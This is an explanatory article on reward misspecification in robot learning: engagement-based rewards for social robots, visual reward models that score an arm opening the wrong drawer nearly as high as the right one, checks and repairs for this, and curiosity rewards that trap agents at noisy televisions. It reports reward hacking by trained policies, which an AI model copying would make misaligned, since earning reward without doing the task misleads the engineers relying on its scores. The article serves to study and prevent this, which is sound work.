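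*Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022) describes how Lathuilière and colleagues trained a robot to direct its gaze, using a reward based on where it saw and heard people relative to its camera's field of view. Such a reward measures whether people are in view, but not whether they want the robot to look at them.

Del Duchetto and Hanheide's own robot, Lindsey, is the closest real counterpart to the garden guide. Lindsey gives tours of the archaeological gallery of a museum in Lincoln, England. About once a second, a neural network uses the robot's camera to estimate how engaged the visitors are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program averages these estimates over each action, such as describing an exhibit, and sorts the average into low, medium or high. It then draws the reward at random from the corresponding third of the scale. Over eight weeks, the robot learned what order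 to visit the exhibits in and when to add a longer description.

Visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour than under the old fixed routine, and the rate of completed tours rose by about 30%. Both figures returned to their earlier levels when the researchers brought back the fixed routine for two weeks, so the learned policy was probably responsible. But measured engagement, which the robot was supposed to maximise, was lower during the learning period than before or after.

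Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks may have affected the engagement estimates after the museum reopened from its Covid closure. If so, the reward depended on a nuisance feature, since wearing a mask reveals little about a visitor's interest in archaeology. But masks don't easily explain why the estimates recovered during the two-week check, unless fewer visitors were wearing them by then.

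The reward formula is another possible explanation. Every action earns something, and the robot maximises the total over a tour, not the average. A low-engagement action earns one sixth of a point on average and a high-engagement action earns five sixths, so five extra actions in front of bored visitors earn as much as one in front of fascinated visitors. The researchers note that their reward favours longer tours for this reason. Such a reward could produce longer tours with lower average engagement, but visitors were free to leave at any time, so the fact that they stayed is some evidence that they were interested.

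Camera images may also be a poor measure of engagement in a museum, where someone who looks away from the guide may be looking at the exhibit. The paper illustrates low engagement with a girl looking elsewhere and high engagement with a man looking at the robot's screen. A robot that learned to keep faces turned towards itself would score well by distracting people from what they came to see. The results don't show that Lindsey did this.

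Neither the handshake experiments nor the museum study documents a robot that learned to pursue an irrelevant object because the object raised its reward, but they were not designed to find one. They measured how long people stayed, whether they shook hands and whether observers approved. They did not vary one visual cue at a time to see which one the reward or the robot depended on.

The clearest documented case is the reward function in Kingsford's *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (2022), which had not yet been used to train a robot. It combined models that recognise emotions from faces and voices into a single score. The face model identified the right emotion in 69% of test images, but the voice models were right only about a third of the time. Kingsford tested the combined score on 437 ten-second YouTube clips, which people had labelled by how desirable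 it would be for a robot to have caused each scene. The correlation between score and labels was 0.491, so a straight-line fit to the score would account for about 24% of the variation in the labels.

The worst errors came from scenes that people had labelled as neutral. When somebody was agitated or animated but not upset, the models often classified the emotion as fear or anger, because they did not separate the intensity of an emotion from its kind. Covid restrictions prevented the planned experiments with robots, so nobody knows what a robot would have learned from this score. If fear and anger lower the reward, a guide robot could lose points whenever a child got excited about a butterfly, and it might learn to favour quieter people.

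## How vision models that score a robot reward the wrong object

Rewards based on choices, handshakes or facial expressions require a person, which is a problem when a robot arm has to practise opening a drawer 5,000 times. Engineers can write a reward by hand instead, but a camera image doesn't include a measurement of how far the drawer is open, and the workarounds tend to be fragile. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that tracks coloured pixels in part of the image to decide whether an object is in the right place. Many researchers now use a *visual reward model*, a neural network that takes a written instruction and camera images of an attempt, and returns a score.

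Some of these models give an arm that opens the wrong drawer nearly the same score as one that opens the right drawer. A robot that trains on such scores can end up opening both drawers more often. Its success rate goes up, so an engineer who watches only that number will not notice the problem.

### From a video to a score

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys visual reward models, which differ in what they receive and return. Some receive a single image, which is quick to process but ambiguous, because similar scenes can mean different things depending on what happened earlier. Others receive a sequence of images, or a pair to compare, such as the scene before and after a movement. The goal is usually a written instruction, but it can be a picture of the finished job. Most models return a number for the probability of success or the progress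 so far.

The simplest approach needs no training on robots. A program gives a general vision-language model the images, asks whether the task is complete, and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Other models were trained further on scored videos of robots. One of these, Robometer, can take eight frames from an attempt and return the probability that the robot has succeeded by the last frame. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced another, RoboReward-8B, which scores a whole attempt from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress that misses a major requirement, and 5 means the robot met every requirement.

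Training such a model requires examples of failure, but the large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes. Lee and colleagues therefore kept the videos and changed the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt at cleaning the pot, or a partly successful attempt at putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. Without these artificial failures in training, their smaller model's average error on a test set rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points on the five-point scale.

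The resulting scores are good enough to train a real robot. Lee and colleagues started with an arm that occasionally succeeded at two tasks, and let it practise with rewards from three sources. The table gives its success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
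| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics | 10% | 45% |

The success rates don't show what the arm did in the failed trials, but there was only one drawer, so it could hardly have opened the wrong one.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues instructed a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. All other attempts were labelled "other failure", and in most of those the arm achieved very little. The simulator recorded the drawers' positions, so these counts didn't depend on any reward model's scores.

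The arm's policy was first trained on demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded in 17.2% and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The only reward was a visual reward model's score at the end of each attempt. As a control, they repeated the training with a reward based on how far the middle drawer had really opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

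| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in each of the five training runs with Robometer and each of the three with RoboReward-8B. The control used the same cabinet, starting policy and training procedure, so the extra wrong-object failures must come from the reward. Luo and colleagues credit the Robometer team with showing that an earlier reward model, RoboReward, gives high scores to actions on the wrong object, and that training on those scores reinforces the mistake. Their new finding is that wrong-object failures can become more common even while success rises.

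The effect carried over to a physical arm. Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet and ran the policies on it without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials before reinforcement learning, 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, and 10.0% after training on the drawer's true opening. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true opening. The Robometer-trained arm opened the wrong drawer more often than it completed the task. With so few trials, the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards runs from about 4 to 25 points.

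In a second simulated study, with a different starting policy and cabinet layout, researchers traced the new failures by comparing each test attempt before training with the one from the same starting conditions afterward. Across five runs, among attempts that had first failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training had mostly turned attempts that achieved nothing into attempts that opened a drawer, whether right or wrong.

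### Which outcomes become more frequent

A short derivation explains this pattern. Engineers often add a penalty for departing from the initial policy, so that training doesn't wreck what the robot can already do. Let *p*₀(*c*) be the initial share of attempts with outcome *c*, *p*(*c*) the share after training, and *r*(*c*) the reward for that outcome. Training then looks for the shares that maximise

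Σ *p*(*c*)·*r*(*c*) − β·Σ *p*(*c*)·log(*p*(*c*)/*p*₀(*c*)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, is zero if the shares stay at their initial values and grows as they move away from them. β sets how heavily this change is penalized.

At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another can't improve the total. This means that *r*(*c*) − β·log(*p*(*c*)/*p*₀(*c*)) must have the same value for every outcome, and solving for *p*(*c*) gives

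*p*(*c*) = *p*₀(*c*)·exp(*r*(*c*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the shares add up to one. Each outcome keeps its initial share, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

The ratio 1/β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. When it is small, the formula is close to

*p*(*c*) ≈ *p*₀(*c*)·(1 + (*r*(*c*) − *r̄*)/β),

where *r̄* is the initial policy's average reward. Under weak optimisation, then, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its reward is above the average. A wrong-object failure doesn't have to score higher than a success. It only has to score higher than the typical attempt, and the typical attempt of a poor policy is a flop.

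On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. With 1/β = 2, the formula gives:

| Outcome | Initial share | Mean reward | exp(2 × reward) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
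| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

The real policies ended at about 27% success and 25% wrong-object failures. The value 1/β = 2 is only an illustration, so the resemblance between these rates and the calculated ones doesn't test the formula. Training harder would separate successes from wrong-object failures very slowly, because their rewards differ by only 0.03. With 1/β = 10, the same calculation gives 61% successes and 37% wrong-object failures.

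Treating each outcome's reward as a constant is a simplification, because scores vary from one wrong-object failure to the next and the exponential gives the highest ones extra weight. Luo and colleagues therefore apply the factor to each attempt separately and then add up the shares. This matters most under strong optimisation, when the outcome with the highest scores comes to dominate. They saw this in a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sets of the random numbers the policy uses to build its movements. In one run, the average Robometer score climbed from 0.30 to 0.79 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that anyone checking the success rate would have noticed.

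For the main drawer experiment, the full calculation predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over all eight Robometer runs, including three later repeats, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Its estimates of size were less accurate elsewhere, so it is a better guide to which outcomes will grow than to how much they will grow. For one reward that combined Robometer with a classifier trained on simulator labels, it predicted a 27.7-point gain in success, but the actual gain was 15.5 points. The calculation can only change how often the initial policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training a whole network also changes the behaviours themselves.

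The guide robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that in most early tours it stays at the gate and scores 0.1. In a few, it accompanies a passing gardener to the glasshouse and scores 0.6 because somebody is walking beside it. Training would produce more tours with visitors and more with gardeners.

### An accuracy figure that hides the mistake

Engineers usually test a reward model before training a policy with it, and Robometer passes the usual test. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850.

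That figure mixes two very different comparisons. Of the 424 failures, 352 were other failures, which Robometer ranked below successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The remaining 72 were wrong-object failures, where the AUROC was only 0.539. The overall value is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.759 + 0.092 ≈ 0.850.

A model that ranked every wrong-object failure above every success would still have an overall AUROC of about 0.76. In the study with the second starting policy, Robometer tended to rank wrong-object failures above successes. Its AUROC between the two was 0.372, below chance, while its overall AUROC was 0.813. In 13 of the 16 attempts it scored highest, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

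To find out what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues kept the same videos and changed the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the average score for every outcome fell below 0.02, so the kind of task affects the score. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.747) than attempts that had opened the top one (0.602). RoboReward-8B made the same error by a smaller margin (4.91 against 4.83 on its five-point scale), although its training had included videos with altered instructions.

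Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the scene. That seems sensible, but RoboReward-8B's result suggests that altered instructions will help only if enough of them change just the object.

### Predictions for two cubes and a block

The rule needs only the initial policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could test it by predicting results in advance. They used a second simulated task, in which an arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The decoy was either blue or nearly the same red as the target.

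The initial policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the target half the time and the decoy half the time. It mostly chose a cube by its position, so when the researchers swapped the cubes, it usually stacked the other one. Each time the arm stacks the decoy, it misses a chance to stack the target, so the rule should instead compare the scores for stacking each cube. Stacking the decoy should become more frequent only if it scores higher than stacking the target.

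Robometer's scores also depended on position. With the near-red decoy, it preferred stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. The researchers made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training (the 0.45 in the last row is an average over both decoys):

| Arrangement | Mean score, decoy stacked | Mean score, target stacked | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
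|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red and blue decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on true success instead of Robometer's scores eliminated the decoy stacks.

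The third arrangement was the same as the first, except that the blue decoy sometimes replaced the near-red one. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube, which pushed the policy towards the target's position, and the policy also stopped making mistakes with the near-red cube. But it may not have learned to tell the colours apart. The target was always in the first position, so a policy could succeed every time by taking the cube from there, whatever its colour.

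In the second arrangement, a correct prediction depended on choosing the right comparison. Decoy stacks scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 over all attempts, so someone who applied the drawer version of the rule would have wrongly predicted an increase. Luo and colleagues had a good reason to compare decoy stacks with target stacks, and they chose that comparison before training. But an engineer with an unfamiliar robot may not know which outcomes compete with each other.

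### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on a set of test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in the researchers' studies, while a single training run took 5,040. A simulator can label the attempts automatically, but on a physical robot a person would have to label them by watching the videos, which is manageable for a few hundred attempts. The check was correct in all nine studies in which the researchers trained the full policy, though they made two of the nine predictions only after training. In videos of the physical arm before reinforcement learning, Robometer's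 average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged the problem there too.

Running the initial policy can reveal only mistakes that it already makes and that somebody has thought to label. In work by Tien and colleagues, a simulated arm learned to spin far faster than in any recording, which this check would probably have missed.

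### Putting the other objects back

If the check fails, the reward has to change, and some obvious fixes don't work. Gentler optimisation only slows the growth in wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score that Robometer gives when the instruction names the upper drawer. Because Robometer barely distinguishes the drawers, the resulting score was worse and ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

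Their successful repair edits the images. After each attempt, a program uses the simulator's record of the eight frames to move every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, then redraws the frames. Robometer scores the edited frames. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show the middle and upper drawers both closed and the arm pulling at nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures on the drawer task dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successful attempts kept nearly all of their score.

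Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the true opening. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, their rate fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies from ordinary Robometer training. Both sets of policies succeeded equally often.

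When the researchers redrew the frames without moving anything back, the wrong-object failures returned, so redrawing alone doesn't explain the result. They also tried a cruder rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. But in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by at least that much, and training under this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

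The repair in effect intervenes on the scene, like moving the butterfly to see whether the robot follows. It needs no labels of success or failure, but it needs a simulator in which a program can move objects separately, and someone to specify which objects the instruction names. It can also miss extra actions, so an arm that opens both drawers gets full marks for opening the middle one. It would suit some tasks badly, such as one where the arm has to move a box to reach the drawer, because the edited frames would put the box back in the way.

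The evidence for the whole account is strong for these two tasks but limited beyond them. Luo and colleagues trained single-task policies, with one to eight runs per reward, and tested only the drawer task on a physical arm. The cabinet's upper drawer was also already open, which made the mistake easy. In the restricted experiments with fixed random numbers, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings, so training on a visual reward doesn't always have this effect.

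### Rewards for unfinished work

A visual reward model can also err when the object is right, by rewarding the robot before it finishes the task. Gumbsch and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, to judge whether a simulated arm had finished its task. In a nut-fitting task, the rewards rose steadily during training, but the arm never succeeded. The model often gave a reward as soon as the arm had picked something up. In a can-placing task, it classified 26.1% of the clips in which the task was unfinished as successes.

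Such *false positives* do more harm than missed successes because they can teach the robot to repeat a failure, whereas a missed success withholds some reward and slows learning.

The remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction and leaves the model alone. It starts with a few demonstrations, three in the simulated tasks, and cuts each into clips that end at different moments. A second vision-language model receives some of the mistakes that the first one made and proposes a clearer instruction. The program keeps the new version if it improves

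(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips approved).

For the can, the original instruction scored 0.739 + 0.010 = 0.749, and the final one scored 1.000 + 0.007 = 1.007. The final instruction eliminated the false positives, which raised the first term, but missed 31.2% of the finished clips, which lowered the second. An instruction that made the model reject every clip would score almost as much, 1.000, but would be useless for training. Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search ten times from different starting points to avoid settling on such an instruction.

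Policies trained with the new instructions did consistently better. On a physical arm putting a lid on a pot, they did about as well as those trained with a hand-defined test of success. Some instructions were odd. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because that matched the model's misperception, and it worked better than naming the correct color.

This remedy might not have helped with the drawers. Every clip came from a successful demonstration, so the search had no examples of an arm handling the wrong object, and the drop to zero false positives doesn't show whether the remedy would help with that mistake. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that an instruction could fit the few demonstrations too closely and fail when the lighting or viewpoint changes.

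### Average error and changes of wording

Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about testing reward models in advance. In three simulated tasks, they found that a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts correlated with the success of the policy trained on it, with a coefficient of 0.83. They conclude that accuracy on recordings is an effective guide to how well training will go.

This is compatible with the drawer results, where training on RoboReward-8B raised success. But the correlation measured only success, and the same training raised wrong-object failures by twice as much. Luo and colleagues also cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025), which proves that a low prediction error doesn't guarantee good behaviour after optimisation.

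Average errors are still substantial. Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on 2,831 real robot videos whose scores people had verified. RoboReward-8B came first, with an average error of 0.665 points on the five-point scale, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.691. GPT-5's average error was 0.811, and the worst model's was 1.607. Errors also varied widely between collections of videos. GPT-5's average error was 0.283 on one collection and 1.366 on another, and even RoboReward-8B's was 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot in Tokyo.

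Some scores depend on how the instruction is worded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) pairs 2,390 of these videos with about nine versions of each instruction, using language models to filter out any that changed the meaning. In one example, the instructions were "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl", and a model gave the same video a 1 for one and a 5 for the other. The table shows how often the same video received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5).

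| Model | Synonyms | Different sentence structure | Action reworded as result, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

Larger models weren't reliably steadier. The two RoboReward models were the steadiest overall, which Jeung and colleagues attribute to the models' training on scored robot videos. Although the tasks were different, the test videos come from the same collections as that training data, which presumably helped.

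However, a model that ignored the names of objects would easily pass a test of paraphrases, so steady scores don't show that a model is using the whole instruction. RoboReward-8B gave nearly the same score for "open the middle drawer" and "open the top drawer", which are different tasks. A useful reward model's scores should stay the same when only the wording changes, but should change when the requested object does.

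### A model that explains each score

A newer reward model seems harder to exploit. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a short explanation at each moment of what has changed in the video and whether it brings the goal closer, then score progress from −100 to 100. Its training videos included many imperfect attempts. The researchers inserted random movements into good simulated demonstrations and played some segments of real videos backwards, so that objects moved away from where they belonged and progress fell.

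Robots then had to learn 40 tasks starting from random movements, with no demonstrations and no reward apart from a model's scores. With SOLE-R1, they reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. With Robometer and RoboReward, they had almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks. RoboReward-8B's good results on the monkey and the drawer came from experiments in which the arm could already do the tasks occasionally.

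The failures differed in kind as well as number. Policies trained on GPT-5's or Gemini's scores mostly failed by finding behaviour that earned high scores without completing the task. Policies that failed with SOLE-R1 more often had low scores. SOLE-R1 had usually detected that the robot wasn't succeeding, but its scores were too flat or noisy to guide the policy towards completing the task. This kind of failure is better for an engineer because a low score at least signals that something is wrong.

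When the model was trained without the imperfect attempts, it gave inflated scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal, and policies exploited those scores much more. Without the written explanations, the scores became flatter and policies learned less, but a smaller share of their failures came from exploitation. The explanations therefore seem to help robots learn, while the imperfect attempts do more to prevent them from exploiting the scores.

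SOLE-R1 still makes visual mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues found that all the models they examined repeatedly missed brief events, misjudged objects partly out of view, and gave moderate scores to scenes that looked consistent with the goal, such as an object close to its destination or lined up with it but not in place. The last mistake is a shortcut much like the one in the case of the spoon that hovered near a patient's mouth.

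There is some evidence that SOLE-R1 can also tell the right object from the wrong one. SOLE-R1 reliably separated correct grasps and placements from incorrect ones, even with unfamiliar objects, in recorded attempts by SmolVLA, one of the policies that had ignored instructions in the grocery tests. When Schroeder and colleagues used SOLE-R1's scores to steer such a policy through a cluttered scene with an ambiguous instruction, success rose from 2% to a median of 12%, though the robot still failed most of the time. Luo and colleagues did not include SOLE-R1 in their drawer and stacking experiments, so it is unknown whether training on its scores would also make an arm open the wrong drawer more often.

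## Why agents rewarded for novelty stare at unpredictable things

Rewards from people or vision models help little if a robot never does anything worth rewarding. Suppose the guide robot earns a point only when it brings a visitor to the glasshouse, and it starts by moving randomly. It would have to cross the whole garden by luck to earn its first point, and until then it would have no reward to learn from. Designers therefore often add a second reward for encountering something new. This works well in many simulated environments, but some things remain unpredictable however often the robot looks at them, so it can keep earning the second reward indefinitely by watching them.

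### Paying for prediction errors

Researchers call the task's own reward *extrinsic* and the added one *intrinsic*. The agent trains on a weighted sum,

*r* = *r*ᵉ + β·*r*ⁱ,

where β sets how much novelty counts. A common intrinsic reward, which the field calls *curiosity*, is the size of a prediction error. Besides the policy, the program trains a network *f* to predict what the agent will observe next. Write *x* for the present observation, *a* for the action, *x*′ for the next observation, and φ for a network that condenses an image into a shorter list of numbers. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use

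*r*ⁱ = ‖*f*(*x*, *a*) − φ(*x*′)‖²,

the squared distance between the prediction and what actually followed. The network learns from everything the agent observes, so its errors shrink in familiar places and stay large elsewhere. A policy that maximises these errors leads the agent to places it has seldom visited.

Burda and colleagues tried this in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with one point for reaching the last room. Agents trained on that point alone never reached the goal. With curiosity added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers also removed the score from the training of 48 Atari games, and one version of their agent still scored higher than random play in 75% of them. In Breakout, knocking out bricks creates patterns that are harder and harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar opening wall. Unpredictability was therefore a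 good proxy for playing well. The paper credits the games' designers, who make sure there is always something new further on and leave out irrelevant distractions.

### Errors that learning cannot remove

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = noise + bias + variance.

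Noise is randomness that no model could predict. Bias is the error of a model that is unsuited to the task, for instance because it is too simple. Variance is the error that comes from having seen too little data, and more experience reduces it. An exploration reward should therefore depend on variance, but the agent can observe only the total prediction error, which combines all three.

If a coin toss counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss, no matter how many tosses the agent has seen. Researchers call this uncertainty *aleatoric*, and the kind that more data removes *epistemic*. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak model or a restricted view has the same effect, even when the world isn't truly random. A butterfly's flight can therefore cause the problem if it is too complicated for the robot's model to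 predict.

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves that, in an idealised problem of choosing among uncertain options, the ideal bonus for trying an option never rises when observations of it become noisier. An agent with clear observations could always add noise to them, so noisier observations can't be worth more. A bonus based on prediction error breaks this rule because it grows with the noise.

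### The path and the butterfly

Suppose the guide robot earns 1 point the first time it visits a new path, and the reward halves with each later visit as its model learns what is there. The robot earns 0.2 points every time it looks at a butterfly, because the butterfly's flight stays unpredictable.

| Visit or look | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
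| Butterfly | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

From the fourth visit, the robot's reward for visiting the path is 0.125, which is less than its reward for watching the butterfly. In a garden with 40 such paths, the robot would make 120 useful visits and then watch the butterfly indefinitely.

The problem is worse when the unexplored path is far away. The robot can collect at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points from a path, however often it returns, and it can earn that much from ten looks at the butterfly. Suppose the path is *k* steps away over familiar ground that gives no points. Walking there and making three visits earns 1.75 points in *k* + 3 steps. Watching the butterfly for the same time earns 0.2·(*k* + 3) points, which is more if *k* is 6 or greater. If there is a butterfly near the gate, the policy that earns the most points may never take the robot to the far end of the garden.

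### A television in the maze

Researchers call this the *noisy television problem*. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, it goes back to two papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. One proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. The other addressed the problem that such an agent can get stuck on random input, and offered the first remedy, which was to reward the agent only for reducing its errors over time. The television is a later illustration, in which a screen of static gives an agent endless prediction errors.

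Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in their games, so they tested the thought experiment directly. They put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) describes agents of this type as stuck at the television indefinitely, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

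### Where the remedies fail

Schmidhuber's remedy, rewarding *learning progress*, works in principle. The error on the path falls by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, while the butterfly's doesn't fall and so brings no reward. Progress is hard to measure, however, because the butterfly's error is 0.2 only on average. If it is 0.3 at one look and 0.1 at the next, a program that compares the two errors will record progress of 0.2, although the model has learned nothing. In the simulated grid of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a method that relied on single comparisons received spurious rewards in the random cells, and such a method can explore less well than aimless wandering.

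In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compare each error with an average instead. A second network learns to predict the average error that the previous version of the model would make in the same situation. The reward is the logarithm of that expected error minus the logarithm of the new error. Without the logarithms, the butterfly's rewards in the example are −0.1 and +0.1, which cancel. In noisy versions of a simulated 3D maze and several Atari games, agents using this method explored more and scored higher than those using rival methods. However, the supporting proof assumes that the noise follows a bell curve of the same width everywhere, which may not be true in a garden.

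Another approach keeps the randomness out of φ. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) trains φ to help predict, from two successive images, which action the agent took between them. φ tends to leave out anything that doesn't help with this prediction, which should include a butterfly that flies about on its own. It might also leave out the visitor. Burda and colleagues warn that this method can lose important things that the agent doesn't immediately affect.

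This filtering fails when the agent has a remote control that changes the channel. A new picture on the screen then shows that the agent pressed the button, so φ is likely to keep information about the screen. The agent in the maze could change the channel, and the television slowed it down despite these features. A butterfly that took off whenever the robot sounded its horn would be just as hard to filter out.

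*Random network distillation* (RND) rewards novelty without predicting the future. One network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list. The reward is the second network's error on the current image. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so the error for a recurring image falls towards zero, and a television with thirty still pictures would soon yield almost no reward.

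Static never repeats, however, and neither does a butterfly among moving leaves. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) let an agent in a simulated maze fill its view with fresh static at any time. An agent with no novelty reward averaged 0.85 out of a possible 1 on the task, and an agent using RND did worse. RND reached about 0.9, roughly a quarter more than RND alone, only when the researchers added a memory of past errors and rewarded unfamiliar patterns of error instead of large errors.

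Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate the irreducible part and subtract it. Their network predicts both the next observation and how much that observation will vary at random, and the reward is

*r*ⁱ = squared error − η·(predicted random variation),

where η sets the size of the deduction. With η = 1 and a correct estimate, the butterfly pays 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. In simulated grids of four and six rooms with a television that the agent could operate, this agent explored widely, while one that trained on plain prediction errors did not. But the estimate itself has to be learned. If it still stands at 0.05, the butterfly pays 0.15, which beats the path's fourth visit. Hou and colleagues object that methods of this kind need massive amounts of data before they filter noise reliably, so noise dominates the early exploration.

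Counting is simpler than any of these. A *count-based* bonus is 1/√*n* the *n*th time an agent sees the same thing, whether or not it is predictable, so even random sights lose their value with repetition. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite grid experiments in which agents using counts reliably avoided the television. Counting can still favour variety over information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves this with a small example in which an agent can carry out an informative inspection or keep a display running, and its observations have four possible labels. Running the display keeps producing different labels, while inspection produces at most two observations with a label other than 0. If the agent's score covers 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.

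This happens because spreading observations over more labels keeps each count low. By this formula, 64 sightings of one label earn about 14.6 points in total, while 16 sightings of each of four labels earn about 26.7. A flowerbed with four kinds of butterfly would have the same advantage over a signpost that the robot needs to read only once.

### Time spent in the television room

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated maze of four rooms with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In one of the other rooms, the agent's observation included a number that changed at random at every step, whatever the agent did. An agent with an RND reward spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as one trained by a method called SGCRL, even after the RND agent had found the goal.

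The effect on the task was much smaller. The noise lowered the RND agent's success rate by about 11% from 90%, and SGCRL's by about 8% from 98%. Coverage can also hide a distraction. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports no harm from a noisy region because its agent still visited every part of a large grid. But the RND agent also covered 91% of the noisy maze, counting the random values as places, and this high coverage was the symptom of its distraction.

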